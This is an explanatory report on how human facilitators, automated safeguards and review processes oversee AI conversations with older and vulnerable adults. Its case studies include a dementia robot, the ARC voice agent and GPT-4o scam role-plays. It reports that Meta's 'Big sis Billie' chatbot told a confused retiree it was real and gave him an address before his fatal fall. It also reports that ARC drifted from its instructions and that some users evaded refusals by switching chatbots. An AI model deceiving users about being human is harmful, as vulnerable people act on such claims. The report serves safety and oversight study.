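# Human facilitators in conversational AI sessions with older adults and other vulnerable users

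## Who the users are and what a human facilitator does

Conversational AI is software that holds a spoken or written conversation with a person. It may take the form of a chatbot, an automated phone caller, a voice assistant or a robot. Care homes, community centres, hospitals, local governments and families use it to provide older adults with company, memory exercises, reminders and check-up calls. Because some users are lonely, frail or cognitively impaired, many of these organisations and families also provide a facilitator, a person who helps the user take part in the session and can step in if something goes wrong. Facilitators may be care staff, relatives, volunteers or researchers.

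### One supervised session

Zhao, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture*, describe a session of this kind for people with early dementia. The activity was reminiscence, in which a person talks about photographs and events from their own life. The session used Pepper, a socially assistive robot, which helps through conversation and gesture but does no physical work.

Care staff who knew the residents screened them first, excluding anyone with severe behavioural or communication difficulties and anyone without a caregiver willing to take part. A researcher went through the consent forms with the person with dementia and the caregiver. Either the person or the caregiver then logged into a web portal and uploaded photographs, with short notes answering set questions on topics such as mealtimes, medications and what the person found comforting.

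The session took place in a quiet, well-lit room the person already knew. The person sat about 80 centimetres from the robot, facing its tablet and camera. The robot gave a greeting and a short explanation, and the person picked one of their own photographs on the tablet. The software produced a question about the photograph, and the person pressed a button and answered aloud. A speech recogniser turned the answer into text, and a language model composed a reply, which the robot spoke and showed on its screen. The conversation continued until the person asked for the next photograph. Sessions lasted between 5 and 30 minutes.

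A researcher and the caregiver stayed in the room throughout for safety. They intervened in the conversation only if the equipment failed or the person had trouble using it. Afterwards, the person and the caregiver each filled in a questionnaire. This was a research project, and most care homes could not routinely spare two attendants for one user.

### Why nobody can check the replies beforehand

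Pepper's replies came from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and composes its replies as it goes. Older systems worked from a script. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) look back on years of placing smart speakers in the homes of older adults. The early devices matched each spoken command to a finite list of templates and failed on anything else. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker answered, "I don't know how to help with that."

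That answer is poor but safe, and an engineer could have read it and every other stock reply before the device reached anyone's home. Scripted machines can still surprise people in small ways. *Developing an effective care model to empower caregivers* (Mazuz and Yamazaki, 2026) describes a small humanoid robot at an Israeli day centre that followed preset English commands such as "dance" and "sing". Nobody could predict whether the next song would be in English or Japanese, although every song was already stored in the robot.

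An LLM has no such list. Its reply depends on everything the user has said so far, and usually on chance, so the same question can bring a different answer the next day. Developers can test a sample of conversations and add safeguards. The voice agent in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) has a filter that screens the user's and the model's words for harmful content, plus written rules for self-harm, medical advice, misinformation, abuse and privacy. Developers can also reduce the unscripted part of a session. *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)* presents an assistant that combines scripted and LLM components within one structured session of mental exercises.

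These measures help, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current techniques do not reduce failures such as invented facts and misleading advice to the level that many high-stakes settings require. This is partly because harm often depends on facts outside the conversation. From the words alone, a filter cannot determine whether a person asking about a tablet has already taken one this morning. It also cannot distinguish a scam from a lesson about scams, such as the practice chats in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where an LLM played the scammer in conversations meant to teach older adults to recognise fraud.

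### Which older adults are vulnerable

A vulnerable user is a person whose health, cognition, isolation or dependence makes a bad reply more likely to cause harm. Age alone does not make someone vulnerable. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026) reports that 57 million people worldwide had dementia in 2019. Roughly 700 million people were 65 or older that year. Milder impairment is more common than dementia, but most older adults have neither. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* keeps the groups separate for this reason. Its developers tried their system with adults over 65 in general before offering it to anyone with cognitive impairment, and they do not treat the first group as representative of the second.

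Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent, while people with dementia gradually lose that independence. Someone with mild cognitive impairment may understand a reply but forget much of it by evening. According to Mazuz and Yamazaki, about 12 to 15% of people with the condition progress to dementia each year, so an arrangement that once suited a user may no longer do so.

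Isolation adds a different risk, because a person who is alone has nobody nearby to contradict a false reply and more reason to keep talking. In UNSW's *Why AI companionship may be part of the future of aged care* (2026), a clinical psychologist at the university reports that aged care residents spend close to half their time alone, that 61% say they feel lonely, and that staff can typically give each of them around 30 minutes a day. The psychologist uses these figures to argue for AI companions, but they also imply that having a staff member attend one half-hour session would use up a resident's daily share of staff time.

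*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that audio-only output frustrated users with impaired hearing. Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with speakers who have dementia. After such a mistake, an LLM will produce a fluent answer to a sentence the user never said, and a user who only half-heard the answer may not realise that anything went wrong.

Users also vary widely in how familiar they are with the technology. The smart speakers that Zubatiy and colleagues studied required exact commands, which people with mild cognitive impairment found hard to remember. Their care partners, the relatives or friends who regularly supported them, tended to take over using the device. By contrast, nearly nine in ten of the people who tried the agent in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* had already used an LLM-based agent, but they came from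 an online research panel, which probably included few novices.

### The harms a facilitator should prevent

False or dangerous advice is the most obvious risk. A confident wrong answer about a medicine, a fall or a bank transfer can cause harm within minutes. The system can also distress a user without making an error, such as when an accurate and polite question about a photograph reminds them of a death.

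Some users may also lose track of what they are talking to. Chan and colleagues warn of deception and attachment when people with dementia relate to a system as if it were sentient, and add that a person's capacity to consent can come and go. Over-reliance builds more slowly, and *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, from the US National Council on Aging (NCOA), lists unhealthy dependency and the replacement of human company among its main concerns for this age group. For chatbot users in general, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* cites cases of emotional dependence, delusional spirals and suicide, especially after long use.

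In a missed emergency, the user mentions chest pain or a wish to die, but the software keeps chatting and nobody who could help finds out. Loss of privacy may be the hardest harm to spot, because a conversation about family and health looks the same whether the recording stays in the building or goes to a company's servers.

Makers of general-purpose chatbots rely heavily on users to guard against the chatbot's mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that they warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking its answers, which makes the user an overseer as well. The warning works only if the user can remember it, doubt an answer and look elsewhere. If the user can't do one of these things, someone else has to do it.

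### Five ways to involve a human

A facilitator can step in at different moments. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a "gate" if the process stops and waits for them, and a "switch" if it continues without them but they can halt or redirect it. Most facilitators of AI conversations are switches, and they differ mainly in what they can see and how quickly they can act on it.

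**Preparing the system beforehand.** A relative, care worker or developer decides what the software may talk about, what information it should have about the user and when it should start a conversation. This person sees only the settings and perhaps the records of earlier conversations. They cannot intervene during a session, but their choices apply to every later session from the start. Baum and Laux compare this to setting the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake in advance, because the brake acts too fast for a person to correct it. For example, a daughter can leave out of the upload a painful photograph that nobody in the room could stop the software from bringing up in time.

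A facilitator who sits in the room has the fullest view. They hear both sides of the conversation and can also see the user's face, an untouched glass of water or a hearing aid left on the table. They can speak or switch the system off within seconds. But the user hears each spoken reply as soon as the facilitator does, so the facilitator can rarely keep the user from hearing a bad sentence, though they can correct it and keep the user from acting on it.

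In live supervision, a human follows the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it, either on site or remotely. A remote supervisor receives only what the system transmits, which may be video, sound or just a transcript. They can cut in or end the session within seconds if the software allows it, but getting help to the user in person takes longer, because the supervisor has to phone someone nearby, who then has to walk there. One supervisor can cover several users, but each conversation gets less attention as the supervision ratio, the number of users or sessions per supervisor, rises. In Wizard-of-Oz operation, the most extreme form of remote involvement, a hidden operator chooses what the machine says, so the user is talking to a human without knowing it.

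In **after-session review**, a human reads or listens to the conversation once it is over and follows up if needed. The reviewer may have the whole transcript, or only a summary or an automatic alert, and acts hours or days later. That is too late for someone who was having a stroke, but it can be soon enough for someone who has stopped eating. A reviewer who reads several weeks of conversations together may also notice a decline that no single session would reveal. Baum and Laux argue that elapsed time matters less than whether the human can intervene before the output takes effect. By that standard, a review the next morning still protects a user who planned to go to the bank that afternoon.

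A checkpoint requires another person's approval before the user can act, for instance to send money. The approver may see only the request, not the conversation that led to it. They don't need to answer quickly, because nothing happens until they do, but the user has to wait and loses some independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control. It warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when requests pile up, but still recommends it for vulnerable populations. A checkpoint can block only actions that pass through the system, so it can stop a bank transfer made there but can't stop a user from acting on bad advice about tablets they keep at home.

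These forms of facilitation address different harms. Someone in the room will usually notice distress, but over-reliance may show only in records covering many weeks. The person who sets up the system has the best chance to protect privacy, because the microphone is already on when a session starts. Most deployments therefore need more than one form of facilitation, though not all can afford it.

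### Notice, judge, act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Whatever the arrangement, a facilitator does this by noticing that something is wrong, judging how much it matters and acting on it.

Suppose a woman tells a companion robot that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because they make her dizzy, and the robot praises her for listening to her body. The facilitator can notice the problem only if they can hear the exchange and are listening at that moment. Attention fades during long periods of quiet watching, and people also tend to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors, which is known as automation bias. The facilitator also needs to know, or at least suspect, that stopping such tablets suddenly can be dangerous. A volunteer may hear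 the whole exchange and not realize that anything is wrong.

A willing overseer may still be unable to act. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs authority, skill and an accurate grasp of the situation, among other things, and the intervention must be available and workable at that moment. The volunteer can interrupt the robot but cannot advise on the prescription, so the useful step is escalation, which means passing the case to someone with the authority or skill to deal with it, here a nurse or doctor. If nobody has told the volunteer whom to call, the supervision fails even if the volunteer was attentive. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of control.

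### Helping and protecting

A facilitator usually both helps the user take part and protects them from the harms above. Helping can mean repeating a question into the user's better ear, finding the button, suggesting a topic or coaxing a shy person into answering. The scripted robot in Mazuz and Yamazaki's day centre posed little risk, so nearly all the work was helping. The robot spoke English and the group spoke Hebrew, so a researcher gave the commands while the manager or the social worker drew people into conversation around it. Some of the older adults learned "dance" and "sing" and gave those commands themselves. With an LLM, a facilitator has to do much more to protect users and at least as much to help them take part.

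The two jobs can interfere with each other. A facilitator who is adjusting the volume is not following the conversation. Tactfully rephrasing a muddled reply so that it makes sense helps the user but also hides a fault that somebody should have recorded. A facilitator who keeps interrupting to protect the user spoils the conversation and treats an adult like a child.

Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may combine, and Baum and Laux regard such double roles as a problem to solve in the system's design. Assigning the roles to two people is one solution, but it doubles the staff and does not remove every conflict of interest. In Zhao and colleagues' photograph sessions with the robot Pepper, a researcher stayed in the room for safety. The team also measured the robot's performance, partly by the share of interactions that ran without technical interruptions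 or manual intervention by researchers, so each intervention lowered the robot's score.

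## Conversations with nobody present

Most older adults who talk to an AI do so on their own phone or computer, without a facilitator. In letters to AI companies, two members of the US Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) cited survey figures in which the share of older Americans using AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Nobody could provide facilitators for that many conversations, so developers rely on automatic safeguards: labels that identify the AI as a machine, filters that block harmful text, and replies that decline a request or point the user towards help.

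### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed his last weeks for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using his family's accounts and the transcript of his chats. After a stroke in 2017, he was physically well but could no longer focus enough to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often messaged friends in Thailand late into the night. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

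Facebook's owner, Meta, had created the chatbot persona, "Big sis Billie", itself. Meta launched the original in 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner, deleted it within a year and left a variant running on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue's first message to it was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. According to his daughter, Julie, every reply after that was flirtatious. He called the chatbot his sister at first, and explained in garbled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused. Later replies declared more than sisterly love and proposed meeting. He asked repeatedly whether "Billie" was real, and one reply was "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked for an address, the chatbot gave him a street, an apartment number and a door code in New York.

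The chat had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name in small type, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal an authentic profile, appeared beside its picture. Julie thinks her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

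On the morning of 25 March 2025 he began packing for New York, where he had not lived for decades. He brushed off Linda's questions about whom he was visiting, and she suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. She put him on the phone to Julie, had him help with an errand, got him chatting to neighbours and finally hid his phone. In the early evening their son called the police. Linda said the officers told her they could not stop him from leaving, and the most they could do was persuade him to carry an Apple AirTag tracker. He set off for the station at 8:45 pm. The family watched the tracker move about two miles and stop by a university car park, where he had fallen in the dark and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support.

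The family looked through his phone the day after the fall. They checked his calls and texts first, then found the chats in Messenger, where Julie recognised "Billie" as an AI.

### Where someone could have stepped in

The relatives noticed that something was wrong, correctly judged it dangerous and spent a whole day acting on it, but they could not see the conversation and had no authority to keep him at home. Once Linda had hidden the phone, she might have been able to read the transcript, but Horwitz does not report whether the phone was locked, and a family worried about robbers had little reason to look for a chatbot. The transcript is about a thousand words long and would have taken perhaps five minutes to read. Showing him that "Billie" was a machine might have worked better than arguing about the trip, but he had already resisted a day of persuasion, and nobody can know whether he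 would have believed it.

Meta could have intervened earlier. Its internal chatbot standards, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. A stricter rule would not have required a supervisor. The messages also contained clear warning signs: the user described himself as confused, the question of whether "Billie" was real came up repeatedly, and an address was included. Software could have flagged that combination to an employee. Horwitz mentions no one at Meta who read the exchange before the death, and because he does not date the messages, it is unclear whether a reviewer would have had days or only hours to respond.

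Having someone present throughout his chats would not have been realistic. That person would have had to sit beside Wongbandue late at night and read his private messages, when he was an adult with no diagnosis and nobody knew he was talking to an AI. His family, who already worried about him, could feasibly have looked through his messages occasionally with his agreement. Meta could also feasibly have reviewed chats that triggered an alert, which would have intruded on far fewer users than supervising every chat live.

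Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. After questions from Reuters, it removed passages that permitted romantic role play with children but left the equivalent rules for adults in place. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tested the persona. It still flirted and claimed to be real, and it invited the reporter to a rooftop bar. *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* (Ax, 2026) recounts that the reporting was part of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026 and led to regulatory investigations and litigation.

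*Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, cites Wongbandue's case in support of a bill in the US Congress that would require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and forbid companies to present them as human. LegiScan's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to a committee. The ban on presenting chatbots as human fits Wongbandue's case better than the disclosure requirement does, because his chat already carried a disclosure and the chatbot's replies contradicted it.

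### Eighteen people who confide in AI

Wongbandue seems to have met his chatbot by accident. For *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had deliberately used conversational AI to express or reflect on their emotions. They were aged 50 to 77, with seven under 65, and mostly used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

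Many participants turned to AI when nobody else was available. Several described lying awake around midnight, unwilling to wake a friend. Others always lacked someone to confide in, and living with family did not always solve this. Twelve of the 18 lived with family, including a man of 75 who did not want to lose face by telling friends or neighbours about personal problems. A woman of 77 who lived alone avoided complaining to her son in case he thought she was nagging. Another participant valued having a private space where no one could see what she typed. AI appealed to these users partly because no one else was present, and a facilitator in the room would have removed that appeal.

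Most of the safeguards users encountered were suggestions to talk to friends, relatives or a support service. A 58-year-old woman experienced this as rejection. A 50-year-old man described it as the AI taking control of him, because the software had determined whether the conversation could go on. People were also upset when the chatbot followed warm, encouraging replies with a reminder that it was only a machine. A 68-year-old woman felt that such an ending left her "totally being wiped off". A 76-year-old woman who lived alone predicted that she would have a breakdown if the AI refused to help when she had no one else.

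Some participants worked around the safeguards by rephrasing the question, trying again later or moving to a different chatbot. One man kept switching until he got the answer he wanted. A user may therefore keep trying after one company's chatbot refuses, and the next chatbot may have weaker safeguards.

Participants wanted chatbots to have some limits. One suggested that criminal matters might need firm limits, and another accepted refusals of medical advice. For emotional conversations they preferred gentler signals, such as an indicator that changes gradually or a choice between continuing and stopping. One man suggested that the software should respond to early signs of distress, such as repeated mentions of sleeplessness, before the situation became serious. Shi and colleagues endorse much of this but think the system must interrupt when there is a credible risk of harm to the user or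 others. They also acknowledge that keeping a conversation going could deepen reliance on AI or delay professional help.

The interviews are good evidence of how redirection feels, but not of whether it protects anyone. The researchers relied on participants' memories and recruited relatively experienced users who already confided in AI. Someone who followed a chatbot's suggestion to call a friend and then stopped using the chatbot would have been less likely to volunteer.

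The Wongbandue case also raises a problem for their preferences. The unobtrusive banner and small "AI" label resemble the gentle signals that some participants wanted, and Wongbandue either missed them or did not understand them. The blunt reminder that hurt the 68-year-old woman might have saved him. The interviewees knew they were talking to software and disliked hearing it at the wrong moment, while he was asking because he did not know.

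### The ARC study: 473 sessions at a distance

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, a study led from Cornell Tech, describes ARC, a voice agent that gave structured sessions on mood, memory, physical health, social life and reminiscence to people using a tablet at home. The team enrolled 98 people and analysed the 80, aged 65 to 80, who finished all three days. Together they completed 473 sessions, averaging six minutes each. A facilitator attending every session would have spent about 47 hours in conversations, excluding travel and preparation.

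Before the first session, the researchers told participants that ARC was not a human or a medical professional and checked that they had understood. During the conversation, Microsoft's content filter blocked anything it rated high risk, and ARC's written rules covered what the filter let through. If a user mentioned suicide, ARC was supposed to acknowledge the distress, give the number of a crisis line or the emergency services, and end the session. Other rules dealt with financial exploitation and with users who mistook ARC for a person.

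After each session, a separate language model wrote a summary that included a distress rating and a safety assessment. These summaries helped the researchers monitor participants' safety, but the paper does not specify who read them, how soon, or what would have led someone to contact a participant. It reports no safety events, but it also gives no count of blocked messages or worrying summaries, and the team did not formally evaluate the filter or the rules. The lack of reported events is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked, especially over three days.

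The sample carried some risk. Eighteen of the 80 participants scored at or above the screening cut-off for depression on a standard questionnaire, and ARC asked participants about their mood in a session on the first day. In other respects, the participants were unusually well prepared. They rated their skill with mobile devices highly and reported little decline in everyday thinking, and 88.8% had already used an LLM-based agent. One participant was left out of the analysis because of persistent audio trouble, which a helper in the room might have fixed. People who struggle with tablets would presumably need such help far more often.

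The researchers chose people without known impairment so they could find faults in the system and the conversations before adding the problems of comprehension, usability and safety that come with cognitive impairment. That order protects the people most likely to be harmed by an early fault, but it leaves open whether people with cognitive impairment could use ARC unattended.

The study did find faults, but they concerned the quality of the sessions rather than immediate danger. ARC covered about 92% of the planned components, which were drawn from established assessments and therapies, in the memory check-in but only 54% in the physical wellness session, although the conversations were coherent and participants rated the system favourably overall. An older adult at home would have had no way of knowing that part of the programme was missing, and an untrained relative in the room might not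 have noticed either.

ARC also strayed from its instructions more often as some conversations went on. In physical wellness sessions, departures rose from 3% of its turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. A facilitator who left after the first minute would have seen few of them. These figures are rough because another language model did most of the labelling. When humans checked 12 sessions, they marked 30 turns as departures, of which the model had labelled only 15. This check was very small, but it gives some reason not to leave after-session review entirely to software.

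### What the safeguards left to people

ARC's written instructions required the model to set boundaries when a user made romantic advances and to state that it was an AI when a user seemed unsure. Similar instructions for "Billie", if the model had followed them, would probably have prevented the invitation to New York without taking up anyone's time. Wongbandue's death is therefore a stronger argument for better rules than for a facilitator beside every user. Someone still has to choose those rules, and a relative who knows the user could help in advance, since the interviews suggest that one setting will not suit everybody.

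Even well-written safeguards mostly end by advising the user to ring a crisis line, see a doctor or talk to a friend. Such advice does not alert the doctor or friend, so the person in difficulty has to seek help themselves. This can work for someone who understands the advice and has somebody to call, but several of Shi and colleagues' participants had opened the chatbot because they felt they had nobody.

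Many warning signs also appear outside the conversation. The Senate letters mention Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who repeatedly delayed recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI for medical advice. A clinic or relative could notice missed treatment even if each conversation seemed calm and reasonable. Neither Wongbandue's family, who saw the suitcase, nor Meta, which held the messages, had both pieces of information.

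On a seven-point scale, ARC's participants rated their comfort with the AI using their chat history at 5.6, and their comfort with ARC passing it to a care partner at 4.8. The questions were about hypothetical sharing, but the answers fit what the interviewees valued about talking to a machine. If people expect worrying remarks to reach their children, some will stop making them.

On 29 July 2026, the Senate Special Committee on Aging wrote to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft to ask how serious a conversation must become before a human sees it, how quickly that happens, and whether the company can notify relatives or caregivers. The senators requested answers by 31 August.

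## Fraud-awareness sessions with a researcher in the room

Deng and colleagues ran practice chats in which GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, played a scammer. This was an unusual case for supervision because the model was supposed to lie to its users, convincingly but within set limits. The team kept a researcher in the room for every session.

### The role-plays

A community centre in Chongqing, China, helped recruit 150 people, and the researchers analysed data from 144 of them. They defined "older" as 50 or above, 50 being China's earliest legal retirement age. More than half the participants were in their fifties, and only five were 80 or over. Two in five had no more than primary schooling. All the participants used digital devices in daily life and could communicate at a basic level. The paper reports no cognitive test, so the results may not apply to people with cognitive impairments.

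Everyone first read the same material on the warning signs of fraud. The researchers then assigned people at random to four groups:

- 33 "experiencers" chatted with GPT-4o as it played a scammer, in an interface that looked like the messaging app WeChat.
- 40 "helpers" tried to persuade GPT-4o, now playing a potential victim, not to fall for a scam.
- 35 "observers" read finished scam chats that GPT-4o had written and security experts had edited.
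- 36 people in the control group did nothing beyond the reading.

Each person in the first three groups went through two scenarios, one about investments and one about health products. Each scenario had three warning signs, such as a promise of high returns with low risk. Experiencers chatted for about three minutes per scenario and helpers for about five and a half, and either could stop at any time. A session, including tests and an interview, took about half an hour.

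After each scenario, participants read a new scam chat and picked its warning signs from a list of six. Their F1 score was twice the number of correct picks, divided by the number of picks they made plus the number of signs present. If a chat contained three signs, someone who picked three and got two right would score 4/6, or 0.67. Someone who picked all six would also score 0.67, so the test barely penalised indiscriminate suspicion. It also included no honest conversations. Participants then rated their confidence in spotting scams and their experience of the training.

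### What people learned

Helpers and experiencers identified warning signs better than the control group did (adjusted p < 0.001 and p = 0.002, respectively), but observers did not differ significantly from the control group. Helpers scored significantly higher than observers when the researchers compared only the three role groups (p = 0.025), but not when they included the control group in the comparison (p = 0.090). The groups did not differ significantly in confidence, enjoyment or ease of use.

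Helpers may have done well partly because they saw more of the warning signs. All three came up in 90% of their chats but in only 35% of experiencers' chats. In 29 of the 66 experiencer chats, the user showed no interest, GPT-4o stopped pushing and the conversation ended early. Showing no interest is a good response to a real scammer, but here it shortened the lesson. The control group also had less practice of any kind, so the study cannot separate the effect of role-play from the effect of spending a few more minutes on the subject.

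About a month later, 84 people took new versions of the tests, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The role groups' scores had stayed about the same, while the control group's had risen slightly. Only 17 experiencers and 17 observers remained, so the follow-up could easily have missed a real difference, and it is unclear whether the benefit seen on the day of the session lasts.

### The stop rule

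Deng and colleagues used a prompt to restrict what GPT-4o could write. It explained the educational purpose, allowed only the listed warning signs and asked for short replies. Because they could not be certain that the model would comply, they also held every session in person, with a researcher present throughout. The researcher would end the session immediately if GPT-4o produced unintended content or showed signs of doing so. This did not happen in the main study or the pilot.

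One researcher supervised each participant live and could intervene in only one way. Otherwise, the researchers stayed out of the task. They could help someone find the "send" button but not decide what to reply. Unlike someone operating a robot from beside it, they could not control the next message.

Clinicians who supervise AI conversations may have written stopping criteria, but Deng and colleagues list none, so their rule left much to judgment. The list of permitted tricks included falsely claiming to be a medical expert but not asking for the user's real bank details. The researcher had to tell permitted tricks from forbidden ones while reading along on someone else's tablet, laptop or phone.

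In practice, the researchers protected participants mainly by reassuring them. A few participants worried that the scam was real, and the researchers explained on the spot that it was an exercise. One experiencer objected to even looking at a scammer's messages but accepted the exercise after hearing its purpose again. Some helpers thought the supposed victim was another scammer, and one continued to think so despite repeated explanations. None of this counted as an incident, because the rule covered what the model wrote and not how the user reacted to it. The paper does not give the number of these clarifications, although they are the clearest sign of what a person in the room contributed.

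### What zero incidents proves

Deng and colleagues write that having researchers present "proved effective" as a safeguard. But nobody had to stop a session, so the study did not test whether a researcher would recognise bad content in time. It does give some information about how often GPT-4o produced such content.

Suppose each conversation independently has the same chance, p, of an incident. The chance of n conversations without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications,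 for any n above 30.

Of the 144 participants, 71 were observers or controls who never chatted with the live model. The other 73 had two conversations each, so the failure rate should be calculated from 146 conversations. None of them had a failure, and the rule of three therefore puts the upper limit at 3/146, or about 2.1%. This result is compatible with a system that never fails and with one that fails about once in 49 conversations. At the upper limit, a community centre that held 1,000 of these conversations a year could expect about 20 incidents. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 conversations without a failure. At two per half-hour session, that would require 750 hours of a researcher's time.

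Even the 2.1% assumes that a person's second conversation is as informative as a new person's first, which is probably false. Someone who answers the investment scammer with two curt refusals is likely to treat the health scammer the same way, and may never write anything that would cause the model to deviate from its intended behavior. To correct for this, statisticians divide n by the "design effect", which *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of conversations per person. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for duplicates.

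Nobody can estimate the ICC of incidents from a study that had none. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* had the same difficulty with children who received repeated dental treatments, so it calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The same approach gives limits of 2.1%, 3.1% and 4.1% for the fraud study. The last figure is 3/73, which counts people instead of conversations.

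The correction matters more when each person has many sessions. The voice agent ARC was used in 473 sessions by 80 people, also with no reported safety events. The upper limit on the rate of such events is 0.6% if all the sessions were independent, but 3.8% if each person is counted only once.

Corrections of this kind don't extend the result to different conditions. The 146 conversations were all short, with one model and two topics, and most participants were in their fifties and sixties. Heavier use can also expose failures that a small trial misses. To forecast such failures before they occur, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad output, then use the highest of those probabilities to predict failures across up to a thousand times as many queries.

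A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking about this, and about how many people they studied and for how long. Deng and colleagues looked fairly thoroughly. A researcher attended each session, and two of the authors later went through the chats to mark which permitted warning signs had appeared. Their paper does not mention a similar search for forbidden content.

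It is also unclear how much the researcher's presence contributed to the absence of adverse events. *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 391 Chinese undergraduates through LLM scam simulations on an online platform, apparently without anyone watching. The safeguards were a disclaimer, a keyword that ended the simulation, a limit of five rounds and an automatic debriefing. That study recorded no adverse events either, so having someone in the room was evidently not necessary for that result. However, the students were younger and used a different model, and a student who became upset while alone might not have reported it.

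### What participants did not know about the LLM

Participants knew that they were taking part in online fraud education. During the consent process, the researchers did not tell them that an LLM would write the messages, because they thought this might influence participants' responses. They told experiencers that they would chat with "another person". At the end, the researchers fully explained the LLM's role and invited participants to discuss it in the feedback interview, which also covered whether the other party had seemed human or machine. Some participants were suspicious. One noticed that replies arrived instantly, and another guessed that the scammer might be "virtual". The paper does not report whether anyone objected to the omission.

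An ethics board approved the study, and participants went only about half an hour without being told they were writing to an AI. But the omission made supervision more important. People who think they are writing to a human have no reason to watch for an LLM's typical mistakes, so only the researcher knew to look for them. The omission may also have increased participants' fear of a real scam, since a supposed stranger on a messaging app is harder to dismiss than a labelled machine. If GPT-4o had made a mistake, the researcher would have had to explain both the error and the AI to someone who was already uneasy.

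For unsupervised use, Deng and colleagues recommend a preview of the exercise, a visible educational logo and a check that the user understands it is a simulation. A community centre would have no experimental reason to conceal the LLM, so it could also tell users about it in the introduction. Such disclosure need not spoil the exercise. Yuan and colleagues told their students in advance that the scam was a simulation, and the students still averaged 57 out of 77 on a scale of immersion in the story.

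### Thirty-five residents in one room

The one-to-one sessions in Chongqing took roughly 72 hours of contact time for 144 people, and Deng and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible on a large scale. A group session takes much less researcher time per person. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 35 residents from the independent units of a retirement community in the US Pacific Northwest tried a voice chatbot together for 90 minutes. Of the 25 who completed the surveys, 14 were 80 or older and 18 had a master's degree or doctorate.

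For the first half hour, the facilitators explained what LLMs can and cannot do, including that they make mistakes, and answered questions. They then demonstrated the chatbot for 15 minutes. For the remaining 45 minutes, residents tried it on their own devices or on tablets the team provided, while the facilitators took more questions. Residents chose their own tasks, with suggestions such as finding a holiday recipe or checking the community schedule. The team observed how residents managed these tasks, but the paper does not report completion rates, the number of facilitators, or any stop rule.

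The teaching appears to have worked. On five-point scales, residents' ratings of how well they understood why the chatbot gave certain answers rose by 0.93, and their confidence in using AI rose by 0.63. Their general trust in AI did not rise significantly, which is reasonable after a talk about its errors. The chatbot scored 60.5 out of 100 for usability, below the usual average of 68, and older residents tended to rate it lower. They complained about scrolling and double-clicking. Ten of the 35 residents did not complete the surveys, and Chen and colleagues suspect that some of those ten were among the residents who struggled most.

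One facilitator dividing the 45 minutes equally among 35 residents would have had 77 seconds for each, while five facilitators would have had about six minutes per resident. A facilitator who reached a table would see the latest reply on the screen but might not see the question that led to it, and other people nearby would be talking to their own devices.

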